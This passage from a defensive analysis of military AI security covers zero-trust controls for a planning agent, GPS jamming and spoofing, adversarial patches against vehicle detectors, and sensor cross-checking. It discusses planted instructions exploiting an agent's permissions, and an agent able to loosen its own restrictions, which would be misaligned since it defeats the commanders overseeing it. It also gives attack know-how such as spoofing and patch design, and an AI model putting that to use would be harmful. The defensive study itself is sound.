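the actions that appear in all three sets. The planning agent may be able to read and merge every track in the brigade. The captain may read them all but merge none, and her task concerns two crossings. The agent can then read the tracks near those crossings and do nothing else. A planted instruction to merge two tracks would fail, because neither the captain nor her task supplies that permission.

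The rule works less well when no particular person is waiting for the answer. The agents in Agent Network scan intelligence systems continuously, so a timer may trigger a request. The US Department of Defense could name a duty officer as the person served, but if the task is to watch everything, T excludes very little. Memory causes a different problem. An agent might summarise a sensitive report for a colonel and keep the summary in its notes. If the captain later asks about the same enemy company, the agent can answer from the notes without calling any tool, so no request reaches an enforcement point. The headquarters would have to keep separate notes for each person, or label every note and check the label whenever the agent reads it.

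Each tool call should be checked afresh because an agent chooses its next step as it works, so nobody can approve all its calls in advance. Without a new check, an attacker can exploit a permission that should have expired, as in the agencies' customer-support scenario. The agencies also want to bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing authority to other agents without an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

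That prohibition may soon be hard to keep. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared network. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, reports that Stanton wants agents to handle cyber defence and change network settings automatically, because people will be too slow against attackers who use AI. An agent that can change the settings of enforcement points can loosen the restrictions on itself, by mistake or under an enemy's influence.

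Finally, the log should record both the agent and the person it served. If it records only the captain, she appears to have made 200 requests in a minute, and if it records only the agent, nobody can tell whose task led to them. The agencies want agents to have no write access to their logs, and want a person to review any request to delete a log. They concede that logs of agents' work grow very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

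These controls reduce the confused-deputy problem but do not eliminate it. An attacker's request will still pass every check if it falls within the permissions of the agent, the person and the task.

### How far the United States has got

The US programme sorts its work into seven pillars: users, devices, networks, applications, data, visibility and analytics, and automation. The department lists 152 activities under these pillars, of which 91 make up the "target level" and the other 61 an "advanced" level. MeriTalk reports that all the department's IT environments must complete the 91 target-level activities and meet ten acceptance criteria by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027.

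The NSA has published detailed instructions for implementing zero trust. MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance* covers the opening volumes, which include a discovery phase for finding out what data, applications and devices an organisation has. The NSA released two further phases the same month. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* counts 36 activities in one and 41 in the other, which leaves 14 of the 91 activities in total for discovery. Discovery is harder than it sounds, and *Zero Trust for AI Systems* cites practitioners who say that many programmes "quietly die" at this stage.

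Guidance for equipment other than ordinary IT has come more slowly. In 2025 the department issued separate guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and ships' engines. In September 2025 Randy Resnick, then head of the department's zero trust office, expected to release a new version of the overall strategy by December or January, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Release Updated Zero Trust Strategy by End of Year* (2025). By December his estimate was March 2026, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. In February 2026 MeriTalk still described the new strategy as planned for that year, along with new guidance for weapon systems and critical defence infrastructure.

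It is unclear whether either has appeared. Harper's November 2026 report on the programme mentions the 2027 deadline but no new strategy. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes defence leaders as still working to secure old hardware in December. *Pentagon sets 2030 target for weapons cyber protection*, UA.News' summary of a Defense News report, gives 2030 as the target for starting to roll out zero trust tools to weapons and operational technology. It also quotes a US Coast Guard official who says that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull.

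A recommendation chain runs through equipment covered by both deadlines. The headquarters' servers fall under the 2027 deadline, while the radar at the ford probably falls under the later one. For some years, a well-protected planning agent may therefore receive data from sensors that still have the older protection.

Compliance is hard to judge from public figures. Greg Bird, an official at the US civilian cyber agency CISA, said in a November 2026 speech that 20 of the department's 24 major IT programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025 (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*, 2026). "Begun" could mean almost anything from a plan to a finished system. Some parts of the department report good progress, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and said in February 2026 that it was on schedule. But the department has acknowledged that it lacks the capacity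 to validate everyone's compliance, and in early 2026 it was asking companies whether AI could help.

Identity management, on which every decision depends, looks unfinished. In November 2026, less than a year before the deadline, DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, quotes the agency calling such a system the "critical first layer" of the design. A senior official told an industry audience in December that the department and the services each run several identity systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* reports that DISA plans to start moving the 11 combatant commands to a shared zero trust network during fiscal 2027. The timetable was still under review for Indo-Pacific Command, in whose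 region I Corps is due to receive NGC2.

Many offices may formally meet the deadline, but there is much less evidence that zero trust reduces successful attacks. Bird urged agencies to show that their tools detect threats and limit an attacker's movements, not just count what they have installed. Civilian agencies' experience suggests that even planning for zero trust is difficult. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 5 of 22 civilian agencies had fully addressed the planning guidance the auditors selected. The report did not cover the US Department of Defense.

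A reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, came to light in November 2026. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) cites experts who took it as a sign that the goal of zero trust keeps changing and is never finally reached. That is a fair warning, but we can learn little about the design from the breach unless investigators establish whether the relevant controls failed or were missing.

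### Two proposals for AI systems

NIST's 2020 publication does not cover trained models or the data behind them. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes four layers of controls to fill this gap. The data layer records where training data and documents came from. The second layer uses digital signatures to reveal tampering with the model or the software it depends on. The pipeline layer protects the process of training and installing the model, and the inference layer controls who can use the finished model and what it can do. Each layer has its own enforcement points and a list of evidence for auditors.

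The most specific part is a delegation token, a digital certificate for an agent. It would contain a fingerprint of the exact model, a list of permitted tools with a limit on calls to each, the name of the person the agent serves, and the highest classification of data the agent may handle. It would also state how many times the agent may pass authority to another agent. The token would last an hour at most.

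The preprint illustrates the layers with an imaginary mission-planning assistant that uses about 50,000 secret documents to answer questions. The assistant has five enforcement points: where documents enter, where the organisation approves the model, where it installs the model, where users ask questions and where answers leave. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, describes its work as conceptual, and reports no tests of whether the controls stop attacks. The token it proposes is not available to buy today.

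Braga and colleagues, at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, start from the military hierarchy. Their design for the Brazilian armed forces has a coordinating agent that splits up a request and passes the parts to specialised agents, each with a restricted set of tools and data. They never use the term "zero trust", but several of their safeguards match it. Every instruction must come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, for example, and agents must verify each other before exchanging information. Permissions depend on the type of work:

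| Type of work | What the agent may read | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, finance and maintenance data | Write reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Produce analyses and scenarios |
| Operational | Command data for a theatre of operations | Propose courses of action for the commander's approval |
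| Tactical | Live sensor data from one platform or unit | Issue alerts and suggestions |

Officers would find these categories familiar, so the rules could be easier to apply than a separate list for every agent. The river-crossing agent, however, fits more than one category. Like a tactical agent, it works for one brigade and needs live radar data, but it also reads reports from higher headquarters and ranks whole courses of action. Giving it both sets of permissions would loosen some of the restrictions, so the scheme would still need limits for each task.

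This design is also conceptual. Braga and colleagues propose testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise to measure how often planted instructions succeed and how long human approval takes. Until someone runs such a test, both papers are useful mainly as lists of what a designer should consider.

### When the policy server is out of reach

A brigade can't assume that its decision point is a few milliseconds away, as an office usually can, because terrain, movement and enemy jamming all interrupt its links. Connections dropped even in the July 2026 NGC2 test, when the antennas were not under real artillery fire. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a report on a discussion among US federal practitioners, notes that many government missions have to run AI with little or no connection.

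*Zero Trust for AI Systems* suggests using cached policies when the network link is down. The enforcement point keeps a local copy of earlier decisions or rules and relies on it until the link returns. The copy becomes stale as soon as someone at the other end changes the rules. Lists of revoked certificates have the same weakness, since a headquarters that is cut off has only the last list it downloaded.

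Suppose the brigade loses its link to the policy server at 02:00 and regains it at 05:00. The enforcement point at the track database renewed the planning agent's permission just before the link failed. At 02:05 the corps discovers that an intruder inside the brigade's network has copied the agent's key, and it cancels the key, but the message can't reach the brigade. The lifetime of the cached permission then determines what happens:

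| Permission lasts | Agent works after the link fails | Agent blocked | Intruder's access after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 165 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 4 hours | 180 minutes | none | 175 minutes |

Extending the agent's permission also extends the intruder's access by the same amount of time. A four-hour permission lets the brigade use its planning agent all night, but it also lets the intruder use the agent all night.

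Most outages will not coincide with a stolen key, but an enemy who has stolen one has a good reason to jam the link, because jamming keeps the cancellation from arriving. Treating outages and thefts as unrelated can therefore understate the risk of long lifetimes. If the two were unrelated and coincided once in a hundred outages, moving from 15 minutes to four hours would save 165 minutes of service each time and add an average of only 1.65 minutes of exposure, which seems to favour the longer lifetime. This comparison also gives every minute equal weight, though a minute in which an intruder deletes tracks may do more harm than an hour without the agent.

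A sensible compromise is to set a separate lifetime for each action. The agent might keep permission to read tracks for four hours, lose permission to merge them after 15 minutes, and never have permission to delete them while the link is down. The brigade could also run its own decision point to cancel keys locally, but its rules would be only as recent as the last contact with the corps, and the enemy might capture the server along with the headquarters.

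The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. That default is safe in an office, where it usually causes a delay. In the brigade, it passes the work to two tired captains, possibly when they most need help.

### Allies, classified networks and gloves

Commanders also need to share data across boundaries where the rules differ. Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" into it. In his design, the commander can take risks with data inside the corps, but data leaving for the wider network must pass through a security appliance at the boundary, so a commander's bad decision affects only the corps.

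The arrangement depends on labels, since an enforcement point cannot apply a rule about secret data unless the data is labelled secret. The ATARC participants said government agencies still have gaps in labelling. AI makes labelling harder because an agent combines sources. If the planning agent merges an ally's radar track with a US intelligence report that no foreigner may see, a cautious rule gives the combined track the stricter label. The ally may then be unable to see a track that came partly from its own radar.

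Allies also issue their own credentials. Before a US decision point can answer a request from a Polish officer's agent, it has to rely on Poland's confirmation that the officer exists, has the right clearance and still holds the post, and that the agent is the one Poland approved. The US forces have yet to unify their own identity systems, so doing this quickly with a dozen partners looks ambitious. Stanton's public remarks cover boundaries within the US forces but don't include a design for allies.

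Stanton called it "a dream" to give a combatant command a complex zero trust network and expect it to work without training. Staff who configure the rules badly can block artillery data in the middle of a battle, or allow all access to avoid blocking it.

Security designed for an office can be impractical for frontline soldiers in a moving vehicle. The earlier NGC2 tablets required long passwords repeatedly, and a soldier who has to keep typing one in combat gloves is likely to leave the tablet unlocked or stop using it. The single login that commanders requested can be compatible with zero trust. Logging in establishes who the soldier is, but each later request still needs a decision about what that soldier may do. The tablet can present a credential automatically each time, so the soldier notices nothing unless a request is denied.

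A single login is weak because the tablet may change hands. If an enemy takes an unlocked tablet from a damaged vehicle, it will pass the identity checks because its credential is genuine. The background controls then have to detect that the tablet has left its unit, or that its user is opening maps the soldier never needed, and require a new login. Axios does not report which controls the vendors built in or how well they work. A useful test would be to give an unlocked tablet to someone playing the enemy and time how long it stays useful to them.

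### An authorised message can still be false

Zero trust can establish who sent a message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the sender had permission to send it, but not whether the message is true. In the brigade's case, the report that the enemy company left the ford may come from a real intelligence officer with the right clearance, on an approved device, over an encrypted link. The report would pass every check even if it were false because the officer's informant had lied.

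Better cryptography doesn't help when a report was already false before it was signed. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes a Dataset Authenticity Index, the share of a dataset's segments that still match their signed fingerprints. Suppose the brigade holds 200 intelligence reports, each stored as one segment, and three of them repeat a story that the enemy planted before anyone signed the reports. All 200 still match, so the index is 1.0. It correctly shows that nobody has changed the reports since signing, but an officer who reads "authenticity" as "accuracy" will trust them too much. The security appliance at the edge of Stanton's network can likewise reject a file that carries malicious code, but it would probably pass a clean file with the wrong grid reference.

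Zero trust reduces the number of people who can introduce a false message. An outsider can no longer write directly to the track database, and must steal an identity, recruit someone who has one, or deceive an authorised source. Once staff discover a false message, they can use good logs to find what else the same source supplied and which recommendations relied on it. If accounts are well protected, deceiving a source may become the enemy's easiest option. The radar at the ford, for example, will sign and send a false track just as reliably as a true one.

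## Jamming, spoofing and altered objects: attacks on what the system senses

An enemy can make the radar at the ford report a false track without breaking into any computer. Sensors and radios respond to whatever energy reaches them, so an enemy who controls some of that energy can corrupt the recommendation chain at its first step. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing imitates one with false content. An enemy can also change the objects being sensed, by putting out decoys or covering a vehicle in a pattern that makes a recognition model misidentify it.

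### Jamming a radio link

To block the drone's video, the enemy has to jam the headquarters' antenna, not the drone, with a signal that is strong enough there compared with the drone's own. In open space, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the drone is 8 km from the headquarters and a jammer of equal power is 4 km away, the jamming arrives four times stronger than the video. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB is a factor of 100, and a factor of four is about 6 dB.

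Frequency hopping can reverse this advantage. The drone and the headquarters switch among, say, 100 channels in an order only they know. The jammer must guess the channel or spread its power over all 100. Spreading it leaves a hundredth of the power in each channel, which makes the jamming 25 times weaker than the video. A directional antenna also helps because it collects more energy from the drone's direction and less from elsewhere. Encryption doesn't help against jamming, because the enemy can drown out a signal without understanding it.

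A jammer reveals its position when it transmits, so the brigade can fire on it. But the enemy can leave a dozen cheap jammers in ditches and accept the losses.

### What one watt does to GPS

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. The specified minimum for the main civil signal is −158.5 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or about 0.00000000000000014 watts.

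Compare this with a 1-watt jammer 10 km away. In free space, the loss between two antennas of unit gain, which do not focus energy in any direction, is

L = 20 log₁₀(4πd / λ),

where d is the distance and λ the wavelength. The civil signal's frequency of 1575.42 MHz gives a wavelength of 0.190 m, so 4πd/λ is about 660,000 and L is 116.4 dB. One watt is 0 dBW, so the jamming arrives at −116.4 dBW. That is 42 dB, or about 16,000 times, stronger than GPS.

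A GPS receiver can sometimes track a signal that is weaker than the jamming. Each satellite spreads 50 bits of data per second over a known code of 1.023 million steps per second, and matching the received signal against that code can give the receiver a gain of up to 43 dB over noise-like jamming. At 10 km, this leaves the signal about 1 dB above the jamming. An ordinary receiver needs several decibels more to keep tracking, so it would probably lose GPS, though by a small margin.

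The calculation also assumes that all the jammer's power falls within the receiver's band and that nothing blocks or reflects the wave. The second assumption can be badly wrong on the ground. If both antennas stand 2 m above flat terrain, the wave reflected from the ground nearly cancels the direct one. The standard approximation multiplies the transmitted power by h₁²h₂²/d⁴, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights, and gives −148 dBW. If the enemy flies the same jammer on a drone at 100 m, the free-space figure is correct to within about 2 dB. Raising the jammer to that height has the same effect as increasing its power 2,000-fold.

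Military vehicles can counter jammers with a nulling antenna, whose electronics combine the outputs of several elements so that energy from the jammer's direction cancels out. The table uses an illustrative figure of 30 dB for the reduction in jamming.

| 1-watt jammer at 10 km | Jamming above GPS | Signal above jamming after code matching |
|---|---|---|
| Free space, simple antenna | 42 dB | 1 dB |
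| Jammer on a drone at 100 m | 44 dB | −1 dB |
| Both antennas 2 m above flat ground | 11 dB | 33 dB |
| Free space, nulling antenna | 12 dB | 31 dB |

An antenna with n elements can cancel signals from at most n − 1 directions, so four jammers in different places can overwhelm a four-element antenna. The antenna may also lose the signal from any satellite in the same direction as a jammer.

### False positions

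A receiver that loses GPS usually reports the loss, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position. The format of the civil signal is public, so anyone with the right radio equipment can generate it. The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and an error of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 m. A careful attacker starts with copies that line up with the real signals, raises their power until the receiver follows them, and then slowly shifts their timing. In 2013, a University of Texas team used this method to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission, and the ship's instruments raised no alarm.

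The enemy could shift the reported position of one of the brigade's battalions two kilometres to the west. The planning agent would then miscalculate when the battalion could reach the ford, and friendly artillery might treat the battalion's true location as empty.

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft use a similar system, ADS-B. Neither system verifies who sent a report, so an attacker can fake one without deceiving a GPS receiver. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both moored in Odesa.

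Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested how recognition software treats false AIS and radar contacts. They recorded camera, radar and AIS displays from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, England, and added false contacts to the AIS and radar recordings. In recordings limited to one false contact, the models' average confidence in that contact was 0.71 out of 1. The test did not measure how hard it is to transmit a false report, but it shows that an ordinary detector has little basis for rejecting one that looks normal on the screen. Comparing data from different sensors can expose some of these contacts.

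### Authenticated signals and inertial backup

Encrypted military GPS signals use a secret code, so an attacker without the key can't generate them. Europe's Galileo system protects a civil signal with a short tag, which the satellite calculates from its navigation message and a key it has not yet released. The satellite later broadcasts the key, and the receiver uses it to check the tag. To forge a tag, an attacker would need the key before its release.

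Neither method stops replay. An attacker can record genuine signals with an antenna and retransmit them at higher power. The codes and tags are valid because the satellites produced them, but a vehicle that follows the retransmission calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. If that antenna is 10 km away, the replayed signals arrive at least 33 microseconds late, and a receiver with a stable clock may notice the jump. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately can choose the false position.

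Inertial navigation can't be jammed by radio. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the vehicle's movement, and a computer adds each movement to the last known position, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 m/s², roughly a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift far less but cost more.

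GPS and inertial navigation can also check each other. If GPS shows a sudden sideways movement of 500 m that the accelerometers didn't detect, the computer should reject the GPS position. An attacker can avoid this check by shifting the position slowly enough to look like inertial drift. A more accurate inertial system drifts less, so the attacker has to shift the position more slowly to avoid detection.

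### Decoys and false echoes

A decoy needs no transmitter. Two inflatable tanks beside the bridge might be enough to make the planning agent recommend the ford instead. A recognition model that labels them "tank" is making an ordinary error that a human analyst could also make.

Radar has its own decoys, such as the corner reflector, a set of metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back where it came from. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimated that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. They simulated one on top of each vehicle in a set of radar images. Their model's mean average precision, a score for finding and correctly naming the vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors placed at random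 in the scene had no effect.

When the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score rose back to 56%. They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, partly because the bright spot attracts attention. A transmitter that records the radar's pulses and returns altered copies is more dangerous because it can add false objects to the image or hide real ones. It can deceive human analysts as well as software, so an enemy with such a transmitter gains little by targeting only the AI.

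### How a small change can fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model misreads it. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker searches for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying within a size limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model and L is the loss, a number that measures the model's error. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, but the attacker raises it by changing only the picture. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit.

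A simple model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the total shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01. The attacker's changes are a hundred times more effective because they all move the total in the same direction. Much the same thing happens in real networks, though they are more complicated.

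An attacker doesn't necessarily need a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that labelled 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly. An attack built with full knowledge of the network's design cut its accuracy to 8%, and one built on a substitute model with different data and a different design still cut it to 18%. The pictures were small and showed everyday subjects, not military imagery. Walter and colleagues used an evolutionary search that needs only the model's confidence scores. The search keeps the changes that raise confidence in a contact that doesn't exist, combines them and repeats the process.

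### From a digital file to a printed patch

An attacker needs access to a file to change its pixels. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy already inside the network can do worse things than change pixels. The 2025 survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* similarly describes cyber attacks on AI as often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker with such access. It cites the RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent.

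An enemy outside the network can try to hide a vehicle from the model by fixing a printed patch to its roof. The patch covers only part of the image and has to work from many angles and heights and in changing light. Its designers therefore simulate many views and search for one pattern that lowers the model's average score for "vehicle" across them.

An adversarial patch loses much of its pattern when the camera is far away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes a 2 m patch designed for images in which each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so the patch is about 36 pixels wide. With the same camera at four times the height, it would be 9 pixels wide, and most of the detail would blur together.

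A patch is also much less effective when it has to work in every view. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 simulated overhead views, and all 24 made the model miss the vehicle, even under the researchers' limits on colour and design. A single patch meant for all vehicles and heights worked in 10 of the 24. A real attacker can't reprint the patch for every video frame, so the single patch's result is a better guide to how well a real attack would work.

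A printer's limited colour range appears to affect adversarial patches less than people often assume. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printer's range was about 46% less colourful than the range design software normally uses. Patches limited to the printable colours were weaker against some models but stronger against others.

### The RAND study and the tests since

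The RAND study is the best-known sceptical assessment of these attacks for military use. The researchers put patches on a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. In the field, the patches disrupted the models at low altitude, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 m). The researchers concluded that an enemy facing distant sensors might need patches the size of football fields.

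They also calculated that a patch fooling the model in 99% of frames would still let it identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to build a track. This interval holds only if the patch's failures are spread evenly over time. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

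An earlier field test was more favourable to the attacker. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average score for a car fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the lighting and the patch's position. The cameras were about 40 m up in one location and 60 m in the other, both above the RAND limit, and the roof patches measured roughly 1.2 by 0.8 m. But the researchers compared patched cars with bare ones, not with cars carrying a plain sheet of the same size. In their digital tests, random patterns on the roof lowered scores by 29% in one location and 51% in the other, so simply covering the roof may have caused some of the effect in the field.

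*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reuses this test's field results, so only its digital results are new. In the digital tests, a roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern cut it to 20%. Patches beside the car lowered its score more than roof patches did, but the 2021 field results show the reverse, so a designer who relied on digital tests alone would have put the patch in the wrong place.

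To control for simply covering the roof, Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulation, their patches then raised the failure rate by up to 60 percentage points for one segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. For the four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, the increase was at most 2.6 points. The researchers also photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, and none of the attacks succeeded. Their upper bound on the true success rate is 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% they had simulated. At 95% confidence, that bound corresponds to about 21 trials without a success, and an attack with a true success rate of 12.1% would have about a 7% chance of failing all 21 times. The test is therefore evidence against a highly effective attack, but it doesn't rule out the 12.1% success rate from the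 simulation.

Other recent tests look better for the attacker but were easier in important ways. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a 2026 paper, reports 100% success after projecting camouflaged scenes onto 3D-printed models. The test used few samples, and the phone taking the pictures was close to the intended viewpoint, so changes of angle were hardly tested. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, a 2025 paper, also used scale models, 1:24 copies of an Audi, but photographed from various angles and distances.

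At ground level, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with an A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest, filmed from an approaching car. The detector kept identifying the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when it was printed with the patch. The blank sheet is a good control, but a motionless person facing a nearby camera is much easier to hide than a truck seen from the air. *VFACamou* (2026), partly from a Chinese state laboratory, addresses the harder problem of using clothing to hide moving people from drones, and claims strong and stable results in real conditions.

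Later work supports the RAND study's warning that an attack's success in digital tests is a poor guide to its success in the field. It gives less support to 100 feet as a general limit, because the limit depends on the camera, the patch and the model. The study's reference case was a sensor at 25,000 feet and up to 250 km away. A brigade's small drone may fly at 50 m, where the 2021 test suggests that a roof-sized patch can at least lower the detector's score. None of these tests used a fielded military system, so the success rate against one is not publicly known.

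The RAND study also covers only attempts to hide objects. It leaves decoys for future work, though it notes that false detections could overwhelm the people who review them. Its argument that simple tricks often beat sophisticated ones is better supported. In one experiment, a program identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin voice recordings. A carefully calculated adversarial change reduced this to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. An enemy might similarly hide a truck from the brigade better with a net and branches than with a printed patch.

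### Training on attacks and certified robustness

In adversarial training, developers add attacked examples with the correct labels to the training data. In the most thorough version, they generate new attacks against the model as it learns. The approach worked well for the retrained radar model in the RAND study, where the disguise was known and simple. Walter and colleagues had less success with patches that make a camera model detect objects that aren't there. They added 197 patched images, about 10% of the training data, and the model's average confidence in the false objects fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell slightly.

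Other changes to the model or its input have drawbacks too. Zhang and colleagues split the training data among three models so that a defender could replace one whose details had leaked. Each model was weaker than a single model trained on everything, and accuracy under attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. Walter and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered average confidence in false contacts from 0.69 to 0.33 when the attack consisted of small changes spread across the picture. But compression can also erase a real boat in the distance.

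These defences may fail against an attack that nobody tried. Certified robustness instead offers a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain size. In the best-known method, randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

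R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

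If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only about 0.003 within the guarantee. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. Changing a patch 36 pixels wide in the same way goes far outside it.

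More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The software has to run the model many times per image, which may be too slow for live video. It can only estimate the probabilities from those runs, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Separate certificates for patches cover any pattern within an area of limited size.

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change, but the label may still be wrong. If the brigade's drone films an inflatable tank, a smoothed model may label it "tank" with a large certified radius.

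## Cross-checking sources to detect false inputs

Suppose a radar reports an enemy vehicle 10.0 km away, a drone puts it at 10.2 km, and a ground sensor puts it at 25.0 km. Fusion software that takes the mean would place the vehicle about 15.1 km away, where no sensor has detected anything. The median, or middle value, is 10.2 km. If the ground sensor is false, the median is about right, and it stays the same even if the attacker changes 25 km to 100 km. With three sensors, one false reading can never push the median outside the range of the two true readings.

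Two false sensors that agree can shift the median. If the attacker also makes the drone report 25.1 km, the median jumps to 25.0 km. The radar now looks faulty, and software that automatically drops outliers would discard the only true reading.

Fusion software often gives more weight to sensors that report smaller errors, so an attacker can increase a false sensor's influence by understating its error. Suppose two genuine sensors report a typical error of 100 m and a false one reports 50 m. The standard weights are proportional to one over the error squared, so the false sensor counts four times as much as each of the others and has two-thirds of the total weight. A cautious designer would limit the weight of any single source, whatever precision it claims.

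The software must also determine whether the 25 km report is a bad measurement of one vehicle or a good measurement of a second. If it assumes a second vehicle, the map shows both and nobody gets a warning. Other sensors can help if they cover the same place. A radar with a clear view out to 30 km should have detected a vehicle at 25 km, so the lack of a detection is evidence against the report. It is not evidence if a hill blocks the radar's view.

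### How many sources are enough

A trusted voter is a component that receives every report directly and that the enemy has not compromised. To outvote f false sources, it needs 2f + 1 independent sources in total, so that the f + 1 true ones form a majority.

A network without a trusted voter needs more participants. Suppose several command posts keep their own copies of a map and exchange messages to agree on what it shows. A compromised post can report a bridge to one neighbour and a ford to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that if the messages are unsigned, there must be at least 3f + 1 posts in total to reach agreement when f of them are compromised.

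| Compromised members (f) | Sources for a trusted voter (2f + 1) | Posts that must agree by unsigned messages (3f + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Three posts are too few because one post can't always tell which of the other two is compromised. Suppose post A tells B that the enemy is at the bridge, but C tells B that A said "ford". B would receive the same messages whether C misquoted A or A told them different things. With a fourth post, D, the three receivers can compare what A told each of them. If A is sound and C is compromised, B has "bridge" from both A and D, which outvotes C. If A is compromised, B, C and D all end up with the same three values and can apply the same rule to them.

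These exchanges use a lot of radio traffic. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's method, four posts need 9 messages to agree on one value, and seven posts need 156 if they are to tolerate two compromised members. Jamming reduces the number of compromised posts the method can tolerate, because a broken link between two posts can look the same as a compromised post. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit as long as the uncompromised posts can still reach each other, which is a good reason to sign messages between headquarters.

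The 3f + 1 result ensures that command posts agree, but not that the information they agree on is true. If a radar sends a false track, four command posts can follow the method perfectly and all put that track on their maps. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method ensures that every processor uses the same input, even if the input is meaningless, so for missile defence they recommend several radars as well as several processors.

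### Reports that copy each other

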